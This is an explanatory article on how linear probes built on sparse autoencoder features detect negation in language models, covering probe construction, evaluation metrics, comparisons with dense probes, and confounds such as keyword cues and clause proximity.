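# Linear probes for negation on sparse autoencoder features: what high accuracy shows about a model's use of negation

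## Negation, model activations, sparse autoencoders and linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to test whether those numbers carry a particular piece of information. In a language model, that information might be whether a sentence is negated, as in "He is not happy with the price" rather than "He is happy with the price". The probe's input can be the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's internal state into thousands of separate features. Such probes can often tell negated from affirmative text with almost no errors. High accuracy alone doesn't show that the model itself uses those features to work out what a sentence with "not" in it means, and establishing that takes several more steps.

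### Negation cues, scope and minimal pairs

In formal logic, negation is a single operation that turns a true statement false and a false one true. Natural language has many ways to express it, and the word or affix that does so is called the negation cue. *Negation in Cognitive Reasoning* (2020) distinguishes free-standing markers such as "never" and "not", affixes such as "un-", and words with a negative component in their meaning, such as "deny". Some cues are several words long, such as "no longer" and "with the exception of" (*Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, 2026). In English, "not" accounts for 57 percent of cue occurrences and "no" for another 21 percent, according to Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024) in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*.

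The scope of a cue is the part of the sentence it acts on, which Kletz and colleagues define as the area whose truth value the cue reverses. Annotators need more precise rules. In the scheme that *Negation-Instance Based Evaluation of End-to-End Negation Resolution* (2021) describes, the scope includes the subject but not the cue, so the scope of "not" in "He is not happy with the price" is everything else in the sentence. In "Mary came to the lecture with no books", the scope extends across the whole sentence, even though "no" is next to "books".

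The position of a negation cue does not always determine its scope. *Neural Networks for Cross-lingual Negation Scope Detection* (2018) gives the example "I don't think he should come", where the cue is in the first clause but its scope extends over the second, so the speaker thinks he should not come. In another of its examples, "I didn't miss the concert because I was sick but because I was busy", the cue comes directly before "miss", but it negates only the reason "because I was sick", and the speaker did miss the concert.

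Detecting a negation cue is much easier than working out its effect, as *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* points out. The paper finds cues by keyword matching, with some care for cases such as "no longer", which contains the shorter cue "no". Negation probes are usually trained only on the easier task, because their labels record whether a text contains negation but not the negation's scope or how it changes the sentence's meaning.

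Two sentences that differ only in whether they are negated form a minimal pair. The pair about the price comes from *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026), a study of how multilingual models represent negation when they translate. Its English data includes only sentences with a form of "be" plus an adjective, or with a modal verb such as "can" or "will", because these can be negated by adding just "not". Negating "He likes the price" gives "He does not like the price", which also adds "does" and changes the verb. Any difference inside the model between "He is happy with the price" and its negation must therefore come from adding "not", which also moves every later word one place to the right.

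### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "not" is typically one token, while contractions can be split into several. Kletz and colleagues note that the tokenizer of BERT, an early language model, splits "don't" into "don", an apostrophe and "t". A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

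Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps one running vector per token position from the bottom of the stack to the top. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as the residual stream. Each layer applies a linear map to the stream to get its input ("reading") and adds its result back in ("writing"). A layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ computes

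$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The stream at any layer is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. It contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Information a layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it, even if nothing reads it in the meantime.

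Attention is the part of the model that moves information between positions. In models that generate text from left to right, it moves information only forward. In the price pair, the vectors at "He" and "is" are therefore identical in the two sentences at every layer, because "not" has not yet occurred. The vectors can differ from the next word on, and the vector at "price" can carry information about "not" only because attention has moved it there. In BERT and its relative RoBERTa, information flows both ways. Kletz and colleagues trained classifiers on these models to tell whether "not" appeared in a sentence from the vector of one randomly chosen token, excluding the tokens of the negation itself. Accuracy was between 72 and 77 percent, where guessing would give about 50, so the vectors at other words, even some way from the negation, hold information about it.

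### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in these vectors rarely mean anything on their own. Rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so no coordinate has a special status. Individual neurons inside the MLPs do have a special status, but they tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A widely held explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions.

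A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the sharing. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The encoder computes how strongly each dictionary entry is active, and the decoder adds the entries up again:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

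ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry $z_f$ is the activation strength of one SAE feature on the token in question, and column $f$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that feature's decoder direction, the vector that the feature contributes to the sum. In the classic version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second charges for activity, at a rate set by $\lambda$. The decoder directions usually have length one. Otherwise the network could dodge the charge by making every $z_f$ tiny and every direction long. Later designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the $k$ largest activations (TopK), or ReLU with a learned threshold for each feature (JumpReLU).

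The second term makes the dictionary useful by requiring that only a few features be active at once. Bricken and colleagues used a dictionary of 4,096 features to study activations with 512 dimensions, and with that many features, infinitely many combinations can add up to the same vector. The requirement narrows the choice and leaves a short list of features for each token, which a person can inspect one by one. The SAEs Nguyen and colleagues used have between roughly 16,000 and 64,000 features, of which about 50 to 150 are active on an average token. Researchers rarely have to train these dictionaries themselves. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), for example, provides a set covering every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models.

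Some features look like negation features. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, lists one from layer 7 of the small model GPT-2 under the label "phrases indicating a negation or exclusion". It is active on 0.038 percent of tokens. A language model wrote the label, which may be too broad. The next tokens that the feature's direction promotes most include "avail", "particular" and "xious", which can all follow the letters "no", so the feature may respond only to those letters.

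The price pair shows how much such features can vary. Nguyen and colleagues picked out one negation feature in each of three models. The feature in Gemma-3-4B is active mainly on the cue itself, "not". The one in Llama-3.1-8B responds to words in the negated context, and the one in Qwen3.5-9B responds to both. All three largely separate negated sentences from affirmative ones, but at different words.

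The reconstruction is never exact. What the SAE leaves over is the error term,

$$\varepsilon = x - \hat{x},$$

and it can be sizeable. For one SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives an explained variance of 0.75, which leaves a quarter of the variation outside the features. Putting the reconstruction in place of the real activation raises the model's prediction loss only from 2.94 to 3.05, against 12.44 when the activation is knocked out altogether. So most of what matters for predicting the next token survives, on average. An average over ordinary text says little about a particular distinction such as negation, though.

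Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the SAE's error vector, so the error is not just noise. It could contain information about negation that is available to later layers but not to a probe on the SAE features.

The training objective also leaves out a feature's effect on the model's output, since it rewards only a sparse and accurate copy of $x$. As Bricken and colleagues point out, this let them use those effects afterwards as an independent check on the features.

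### The linear probe

A linear probe gives each input number a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a prediction. For a yes-or-no label such as negation presence, a probe on SAE features has the form

$$p(\text{negated}) = \sigma(w^\top z + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

where $z$ holds the feature activations, $w$ the weights and $b$ a constant. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When $w^\top z + b$ is above zero, the probability exceeds one half and the probe answers "negated". Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, on texts with known labels, while the language model and the SAE stay frozen.

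If every weight is zero except the one for the Gemma feature that responds to "not", the probe just applies a threshold to that feature's value. It would classify the price pair correctly if it used the value at the cue. With hundreds of non-zero weights, the probe can combine many weak signals. The builder chooses the features, the layer, and how to combine the tokens of a text into one input vector. "Linear" describes only the path from $z$ to the answer. The full path from the raw activation to the answer is not linear, because the encoder applies a ReLU to produce $z$.

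A property is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations, whether or not the model itself ever recovers it.

### Three ways to intervene

Probing a model doesn't affect its run, whereas other methods involve changing something inside the model as it runs and observing the output. Barez and colleagues cover several of these methods, three of which matter for negation.

In ablation, researchers remove a feature or component, for instance by setting its activation to zero or an average value, and compare the model's output with its output in a normal run.

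Steering adds a multiple of a direction $d$ to the activations, $h' = h + \alpha d$, to change the model's output in a chosen way. If $d$ is the decoder direction of a negation feature, a positive $\alpha$ should make negation more likely in the output and a negative $\alpha$ less likely.

An interchange intervention replaces an internal value in one run of the model with its value from a run on a different input. With the price pair, one could run the model on the affirmative sentence, replace its activation at "happy" with the one from the negated sentence, and check whether the output now implies that the man is unhappy.

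### From detection to use in five steps

Someone who trains a probe, sees a near-perfect score and concludes that the model uses negation is making an argument, usually without writing it out. Its steps are these:

1. The probe separates negated from affirmative text that it did not see in training.
2. So the score reflects negation and not a stand-in for it, such as a topic or a sentence length that happens to go with negation in the data.
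3. So the trained model represents negation at that place, meaning the layer and the token positions that the probe reads.
4. So later computation in the model reads the features on which the probe relies.
5. So the model uses those features to reverse meaning, as when it treats "not happy with the price" as a reason to expect a complaint.

Each step needs its own evidence. The probe's score on new text tests step 1. Step 2 depends on what else differs between the two groups of texts, and step 3 depends on what training added to the network. Testing step 4 requires examining the layers after the one probed, and testing step 5 requires examining the model's output for the sentence.

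## How a negation probe on sparse features is built and scored

Researchers can measure how well a probe separates negated from affirmative text, but each choice they make in building the probe can change the score a good deal, even when the language model stays the same.

### Labelled texts

A negation probe needs example texts labelled "negated" or "affirmative". One way to get them is to generate minimal pairs. Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, write English pairs on 20 everyday topics such as food, travel and health. A program then checked that each negated sentence contained "not" in the expected place and no other negation cue, and removed duplicates. They kept 350 pairs: 150 for training, 100 for choosing settings and 100 for a final test. No predicate, such as "happy", appears in more than one set, so the score measures how well the probe works on predicates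 it was not trained on.

The alternative is to collect real sentences. Kletz and colleagues drew 40,000 sentences with exactly one "not" and 40,000 with none, then trained on 64,000 and tested on the other 16,000. Under this rule, "She never called" counts as a sentence without negation because it has no "not".

Real sentences are closer to the text a classifier will process in practice. But they also differ in topic, length and grammar, and anything that tends to occur with negation in the sample can help the probe. For example, in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, a linear classifier given only the previous sentence predicted whether the next one would contain negation with nearly 58 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

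### Layer and token position

The builder next runs each text through the language model and saves the residual stream at one layer. Middle layers usually work best. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares layers on a large set of classification tasks and selects layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, both about halfway through the model. The exact layer seems to matter little for negation in short sentences. Nguyen and colleagues trained probes on the raw residual stream, without an SAE, and found perfect accuracy in the middle layers of all six models tested.

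The choice of token matters more. A sentence of ten tokens gives ten vectors, and a linear probe takes only one as input. Many researchers use the last token because it is the only position where attention can have brought together information from the whole text. But attention may not have brought the relevant information there, and even if it has, the SAE still needs a feature that represents it. Another option is the negated predicate, such as "happy" in "not happy". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) supports this choice, since it finds that attention heads in the models it covers carry information about "not" to the last token of the phrase that follows it.

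A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which token it reads. Nguyen and colleagues recorded where their three negation features fired in 150 negated and 150 affirmative English sentences. The Gemma feature fired on the cue in every negated sentence, 132 times on "not" and 18 times on "cannot". They do not list the full stop among its tokens, so a last-token probe that relied on this feature would be close to guessing, even though the feature marks negation almost perfectly two or three words earlier. The Llama feature fired on the full stop in 83 of the negated sentences and none of the affirmative ones, so a probe that answered "negated" whenever it fired there would be right 78 percent of the time. The Qwen feature fired on the full stop in 107 negated sentences, which would make the same kind of probe right 86 percent of the time.

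Pooling gets around the problem by combining the vectors of all tokens into one. In max pooling, each feature keeps its largest value anywhere in the text:

$$\tilde z_i = \max_{s} z_{s,i},$$

where $z_{s,i}$ is the activation of feature $i$ on token $s$. The Gemma feature would then register in all 150 negated sentences. It also fired on three occurrences of "the" in affirmative sentences, so a few false alarms are possible, and longer texts give a feature more chances to fire by accident. Mean pooling averages over tokens instead, which dilutes a signal that sits on one word. If a feature has a value of 8 on "not" and zero on the other 39 tokens, its mean is only 0.2.

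Max pooling can hide a feature's response to negation if it includes the first position in the text, which in many models holds very large activations that have little to do with the content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in Llama-3.1-8B a single direction accounts for 97 percent of the variation between activations, but 3 percent when the first position is left out. A feature that fires strongly there would have the same maximum in every text, whatever it did at "not", so a builder should drop that position before pooling.

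Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that max pooling generally worked best for probes that detect harmful requests, but using only the token that marks the end of the user's message worked about as well. They suspect that the model gathers the relevant information there. Pooling also discards position, so a pooled vector can show that a "not" feature fired somewhere, but not which words were negated.

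### Selecting features and fitting the probe

The SAE encoder turns each saved vector into feature activations, and any pooling comes after that. The result is one list of numbers per text, with anything from 16,000 to a million entries, nearly all of them irrelevant to negation. Most builders therefore keep only the $k$ features whose average activation differs most between the two groups of training texts:

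$$\Delta_i = \big|\,\bar z_i^{\,\text{neg}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{aff}}\,\big|,$$

where $\bar z_i^{\,\text{neg}}$ is the mean value of feature $i$ over the negated training texts and $\bar z_i^{\,\text{aff}}$ its mean over the affirmative ones. Kantamneni and colleagues used this rule with $k = 16$ and $k = 128$. Nguyen and colleagues left out the absolute value, because they wanted only features that are more active under negation.

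The rule favours features with large activations. A feature that averages 52 on negated texts and 50 on affirmative ones has a difference of 2, so it outranks a feature that is always 1 on negated texts and always 0 on the rest, though the second is a perfect detector. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) corrects for this by first dividing each feature by its average size when active. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, note the same weakness but keep the simple rule, since they use $k = 1{,}024$ features and the correction seems to help only when $k$ is below about 32.

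The builder has to select features using only the training texts, because with so many features, some will match the labels by luck. Suppose five of ten texts are negated, and 16,000 features unrelated to negation are each active on a random five of the ten. Five texts can be chosen from ten in 252 ways, so about 63 of these features would be active on exactly the five negated texts. If the builder also used the test texts to select features, these chance matches would count as successes.

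The last step is logistic regression on the features that remain. Training looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[y_j \log p_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\Big] + \lambda \sum_{i}|w_i|,$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for a negated text and 0 for an affirmative one, and $p_j$ is the probability of "negated" that the probe assigns to text $j$. The first part is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part is the L1 penalty, which charges for every unit of weight and so sets the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. Smith and colleagues also tried choosing features with the L1 penalty instead of the difference in means, and the two methods gave similar results.

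The builder has to choose the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, without looking at the test texts. When they had more than 128 examples, Kantamneni and colleagues set aside a fifth as validation data, trained on the rest with ten values of $\lambda$, and kept the value that did best on the validation data. They then scored the probe on the test set, which held at least 100 texts and 1,945 on average.

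### A worked example

This example uses four training sentences and three invented features. The first feature fires on the word "not", the second on the full stop of some negated sentences, and the third on words about money. With max pooling, the made-up activations are as follows.

| Sentence | Label | "not" | Full stop | Money | $w^\top z + b$ | Probability of "negated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
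| He is not happy with the price. | negated | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| He is happy with the price. | affirmative | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2.20 | 0.10 |
| The room will not be ready. | negated | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| The room will be ready. | affirmative | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.20 | 0.10 |

The differences in means are 4 for the "not" feature, 1 for the full-stop feature and 0 for the money feature, so $k = 2$ excludes the money feature. Minimising the loss with $\lambda = 0.2$ then sets the weight of the "not" feature to 1.10, the weight of the full-stop feature to 0, and $b$ to $-2.20$. The full-stop feature carries some information, but once the probe uses the "not" feature, giving the full-stop feature any weight would improve the fit by less than it would add to the penalty. The probe classifies all four sentences correctly.

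If the probe instead uses only the last token, the full stop, the "not" and money features are zero in every sentence. Only the full-stop feature is left, with a value of 2 in the first sentence and zero in the others. Training with the same loss gives it a weight of 0.27, with $b = -0.13$. The first sentence gets a probability of 0.60 and the other three get 0.47, so the probe misses the negation in "The room will not be ready." Accuracy falls from 100 to 75 percent, although the language model and the SAE have not changed.

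The pooled probe can miss negation expressed without "not". In the new sentence "The room will never be ready", the "not" feature stays at zero, and the probe gives negation a probability of 0.10. A test set of minimal pairs with "not" would not reveal this error.

### Accuracy, AUC and rare negation

Accuracy is the share of texts that the probe classifies correctly. It is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test set contains negation. If 100 of 1,000 sentences contain negation, a classifier that always predicts "no negation" scores 90 percent without detecting anything. On minimal pairs, where half the sentences contain negation, the same classifier scores 50 percent.

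Many papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen negated text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen affirmative one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_{\text{neg}} > s_{\text{aff}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{neg}} = s_{\text{aff}}).$$

An AUC of 1 means that every negated text scores higher than every affirmative one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The classifier that always outputs "no" gives all texts the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 however rare negation is. In the worked example, the pooled probe has an AUC of 1. The last-token probe scores the first sentence above both affirmative ones and gives the third sentence the same score as both, so its AUC is $(2 + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2})/4 = 0.75$.

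AUC measures only how a probe ranks texts, so a probe that gives every negated text 0.4 and every affirmative text 0.1 has a perfect AUC, even though it labels no text as negated at the usual threshold of 0.5. AUC also doesn't show how many of a probe's flags are false when negation is rare. If a probe catches 95 of 100 negated sentences and wrongly flags 5 percent of 900 affirmative ones, 45 of its 140 flags, almost a third, are false. For cases like this, Tyagi and Heimersheim also report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the share of positives the probe finds when the threshold is set so that it wrongly flags only 1 percent of the negatives.

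Rare classes affect training too. With one to ten examples of spam, Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on all 1,750 ordinary emails instead of cutting these down to match the number of spam examples. This raised AUC by an average of 0.045 across their five best probes. They weighted errors on the rare class more heavily in the loss, so that a probe couldn't get a low loss by always answering "no".

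### Do sparse features make better probes?

A dense probe takes the raw activations as input and needs no SAE. If SAE features were close to the concepts a model works with, one might expect a probe built on a few of them to learn from fewer examples, ignore bad labels and carry over to new kinds of text. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a text contains the phrase "living room". None of the tasks is about negation, but the phrase tasks resemble negation detection because they also depend on whether a particular expression is present.

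Kantamneni and colleagues built their SAE probes from the last token, using difference-in-means selection and L1 logistic regression, as described above. They compared these probes with five methods on the raw activations, namely ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. With so many methods, one will look best on any given test set by luck, so for each task they picked the method with the best validation AUC and recorded only that method's test AUC. They did this once with the five methods alone and once with SAE probes added, a comparison they call the "quiver of arrows". The difference between the two results is what a practitioner would gain by having SAE probes available.

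With plenty of clean, balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC fell slightly. The study then made the conditions harder in four ways.

| Condition | What changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent of examples positive | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain |
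| Covariate shift | Test texts of a different kind, on 8 tasks | Often worse than dense logistic regression |

With label noise and covariate shift, the validation data no longer resembled the test data and could not be used to choose a probe, so they compared an SAE probe directly with dense logistic regression. The main results are for Gemma-2-9B. They repeated every experiment except covariate shift on Llama-3.1-8B, and SAE probes again brought no improvement.

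One feature detected "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but under covariate shift, when the test texts were in French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase. Negation features may handle a change of language better. The Gemma feature that Nguyen and colleagues examined fired on "pas" in all 150 of their negated French sentences and on the Vietnamese negation word in all 150 Vietnamese ones. They did not test affixes such as "un-", or verbs such as "fail" that are negative only in meaning.

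Some earlier work found an advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues traced at least part of it to weak baselines. On 60 of the tasks, last-token SAE probes beat last-token dense probes 2.2 percent of the time. Max pooling raised that to 19.6 percent, but it suits SAE features and not raw activations, whose individual coordinates mean little. When they gave the dense probes a more suitable form of pooling, which learns how much weight to put on each token, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 percent.

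Later work has mostly confirmed the result. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reran the comparison and got the same score, 92.21, for SAE features and raw activations. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a slower procedure that searches for the best sparse code for each activation raised it to 92.38. A new SAE design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat older ones on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, but only marginally on the 113 tasks. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026) the activations are artificial and the true features known, so noisy labels can't be to blame for a gap. There, supervised probes on the raw activations reached an average F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that are correct.)

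Smith and colleagues found a likely reason for the gap while studying harmful requests. Their dense probe scored almost perfectly, even on new datasets and new kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Probes on about 20 SAE features matched it on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on new ones. The team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, this probe scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on new ones. So the error term, the part of the activation that the SAE leaves out, held information that mattered mainly on new prompts.

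The dispute is not entirely settled. Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE classifiers do better than classifiers on the last token's raw activations. In a survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues compare the two papers. They conclude that the choice of baseline matters but can't be assumed to explain the whole disagreement, because the models, data and feature selection also differ. Even if SAE and dense probes score equally, that doesn't show that SAE features are the wrong units. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a list of a model's true variables might help a probe only slightly, because a dense probe with enough data can find the right direction without it.

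### Probing to classify and probing to explain

For many purposes, a probe only needs to classify well, whether or not the language model itself relies on the same features. Someone who wants to flag negated sentences for a translator to double-check needs a classifier that finds most of them, raises few false alarms and stays accurate on later text. Once the model has processed the text, running a probe takes almost no additional compute. If a dense probe or a simple search for negation words works as well, the builder can use that instead.

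A practical advantage of SAE features is that a person can inspect the selected features and judge whether they make sense. Smith and colleagues found that a question-mark feature was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests because only their harmless dataset contained questions. They fixed the data before training the final probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82 and fired mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In a third case, a feature that fires on ungrammatical text often contradicted the labels of CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote disagreed with a quarter of the labels.

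Dense probes could have exposed at least some of these faults. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their dense probe for ChatGPT's writing over millions of tokens of ordinary text and found that it, too, responded most strongly to punctuation. Feature lists also depend on the particular SAE. In five models Delisle and Tan studied, only 47 to 63 percent of features had a close match in a second SAE trained on the same data from a different random start. This hardly matters for cleaning a dataset, since one revealing feature is enough.

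Accurate prediction isn't enough to explain the model because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues write, "A useful predictor need not identify a variable the source model uses." They ask that a claim about prediction be supported by held-out performance, a fair baseline and checks for confounding, and that a claim about mechanism be supported by interventions that change the model's behaviour in the predicted way. A dense probe and an SAE probe can both classify every negated sentence correctly while weighting different directions in the same activations, and their scores don't show which of those directions, if any, the later layers use.

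## What a high detection score can reflect

A near-perfect score on new text supports only step 1 of the argument, that the probe separates negated from affirmative sentences. Step 2 is that the score reflects negation rather than something correlated with it, and step 3 is that the trained model represents negation at the layer and tokens the probe reads. Steps 2 and 3 can each be false even when the score is 100 percent.

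### Cue, clause, meaning and topic

"The room is not ready" differs from "The room is ready" in several ways, and a probe could rely on any of them. It could detect the cue word "not", as a text search does. It could pick up traces of the clause, because attention mixes information from nearby words, whatever they are, into the vector at "ready". It could detect that the sentence denies that the room is ready. In real sentences, it could also rely on topic or style, for instance if most negated examples come from complaints.

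Some sentences separate the cue from the meaning. In the table below, each sentence either denies a simple claim or leaves it standing.

| Sentence | Claim | Contains "not" or "no"? | Denies the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room is not ready. | The room is ready. | Yes | Yes |
| The room is not only ready but warm. | The room is ready. | Yes | No |
| There is no doubt that the room is ready. | The room is ready. | Yes | No |
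| The room is ready, and someone has written "not" on its door. | The room is ready. | Yes | No |
| It is not true that the room is not ready. | The room is ready. | Yes, twice | No |
| The staff failed to get the room ready. | The staff got the room ready. | No | Yes |
| The guest is unhappy. | The guest is happy. | No | Yes |

A search for "not" and "no" gives the right answer for the first sentence and the wrong one for the other six. A detector of reversed meaning would get all seven right. The correct label for some of them depends on what the builder wants to detect. The "no doubt" sentence contains a negation, because "no" negates "doubt", but it affirms that the room is ready. It should be labeled as negated if the label records whether a negation is present, but not if it records whether the sentence denies that the room is ready.

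Probe datasets often leave such sentences out. In the English pairs of Nguyen and colleagues, for example, "not" is the only cue. They had a good reason, since this isolates the effect of one word. But the rule "answer 'negated' if the text contains 'not'" then scores 100 percent without any language model. Write $c(x) = 1$ if sentence $x$ contains "not", $m(x) = 1$ if it denies the claim, and $y(x)$ for the label. In such a dataset,

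$$c(x) = m(x) = y(x) \quad \text{for every sentence } x,$$

so a perfect detector of the word and a perfect detector of the meaning get the same accuracy and the same AUC. Collecting more sentences of the same kind doesn't help. Minimal pairs do rule out topic, because both sentences in a pair have the same one, but they leave cue, clause and meaning tied together.

Researchers who pick out single SAE features from such pairs face the same difficulty. Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, collected 50 sentences for each of 145 linguistic phenomena, such as the passive or the past tense, and paired each sentence with a version in which they had deleted or replaced the words that trigger the phenomenon. They then scored SAE features on two probabilities:

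$$\mathrm{PS} = P(\text{on with the phenomenon} \mid \text{off without it}), \qquad \mathrm{PN} = P(\text{off without it} \mid \text{on with it}).$$

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two probabilities. If a feature fires only on the word "not", both probabilities and the final score are 1 on pairs such as "The room is not ready" and "The room is ready". A feature that represented the denial could not score higher. Jing and colleagues also had a language model check what the top features respond to, which may catch some word detectors. Their rules require the edited sentence to stay true in the same circumstances as the original, which is possible when a passive becomes active but not when "not" is removed.

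### Keyword baselines and keyword labels

A probe's builder can run a keyword search for negation words, such as "not", on the probe's test set and report its score next to the probe's. The search's score shows how well those words alone predict the labels. If it matches the probe's score, the probe's score gives no reason to think that the probe detects anything more than those words.

The comparison needs labels that don't come from a keyword list. In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) used a short list of negation words to estimate how often English and Chinese sentences in their training data disagree about negation. When they checked 100 sentence pairs by hand, they found that the list had misclassified 30. For example, it missed "unknown" and flagged the Chinese name for South Africa, *nan fei*, because *fei* can also be a negation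 character.

A better list removes most of these errors. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* uses 214 cues, of which 167 are words with a negative affix, 36 are other single words and 11 are longer expressions. It includes "absence" but not "attention", although both begin with "a-", which marks negation in words like "atypical". In a manual check of 500 samples, 99.8 percent of the labels were right. However, the labels still show only whether a cue is present. "Rather than" and "few" count as cues, and a sentence with "no doubt" would count as negated because it contains "no".

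When the labels come from a list of negation words, a probe's accuracy measures how well it agrees with the list. On a test set with many sentences like those in the table, a probe that detected reversed meaning would lose points for not labeling "no doubt" as negation, and a perfect score would suggest that the probe had learned the list.

A better test keeps the cue constant while the meaning changes. "The room is not ready" and "The room is not only ready but warm" both contain "not", so searching for that word scores 50 percent on such pairs. Another set can change the meaning without the usual cues, as in "The staff failed to get the room ready" and "The staff managed to get the room ready". If a probe does well on both sets after training only on negations that use "not", it must detect more than that word. If it flags "failed to" and "never" but also "no doubt", it probably detects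 a class of negative words rather than reversed meaning.

The two sets should also include several sentence patterns. If every affirmative sentence with "not" has the form "not only … but", a probe can pass by detecting "only".

### Traces of other words in the clause

The word "ready" is the same in "The room is ready" and "The room is not ready", so a probe that reads only the vector at "ready" can tell the sentences apart only if attention has carried something over from "not". That could be information about scope, meaning that the model represents "ready" as negated, or it could be a trace that any neighbouring word would leave.

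Kletz and colleagues tried to separate the effect of negation scope from that of distance in BERT and RoBERTa, using classifiers that detect "not" from the vector of another word. They ran the classifiers on sentences where "not" comes before a word such as "any" or "anyone", and used a parser to mark the scope. In one of their examples, "I see I don't know anyone here, I must leave", the words "know anyone here" are inside the scope and "I must leave" is outside. Words inside the scope tend to be closer to "not", and accuracy fell with distance, so they compared words at equal distances. Accuracy was 2.6 to 3.5 points higher inside the scope, depending on the model.

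On its own, this result would suggest that the models represent scope. Kletz and colleagues then repeated the procedure on RoBERTa-large with four words that don't negate anything, comparing vectors from the same clause as the word with vectors from outside it.

| Word to detect | Accuracy (percent) | Gain inside the scope or clause (points) |
|---|---|---|
| not | 76.6 | 2.6 |
| often | 77.1 | 5.5 |
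| house | 79.1 | 4.7 |
| wrote | 81.2 | 3.3 |
| big | 75.2 | 1.1 |

The model's vectors hold about as much information about "often" or "house" as about "not". For three of the four words, the gain from being in the same clause is larger than the gain for "not" inside its scope, though distance had a much larger effect than either clause or scope. The gains are not strictly comparable, because the scope of "not" in this study is often a little smaller than the clause. Still, the simplest explanation is that the vectors hold more information about words in the same clause, and that scope appears to have its own effect only because it usually coincides with the clause.

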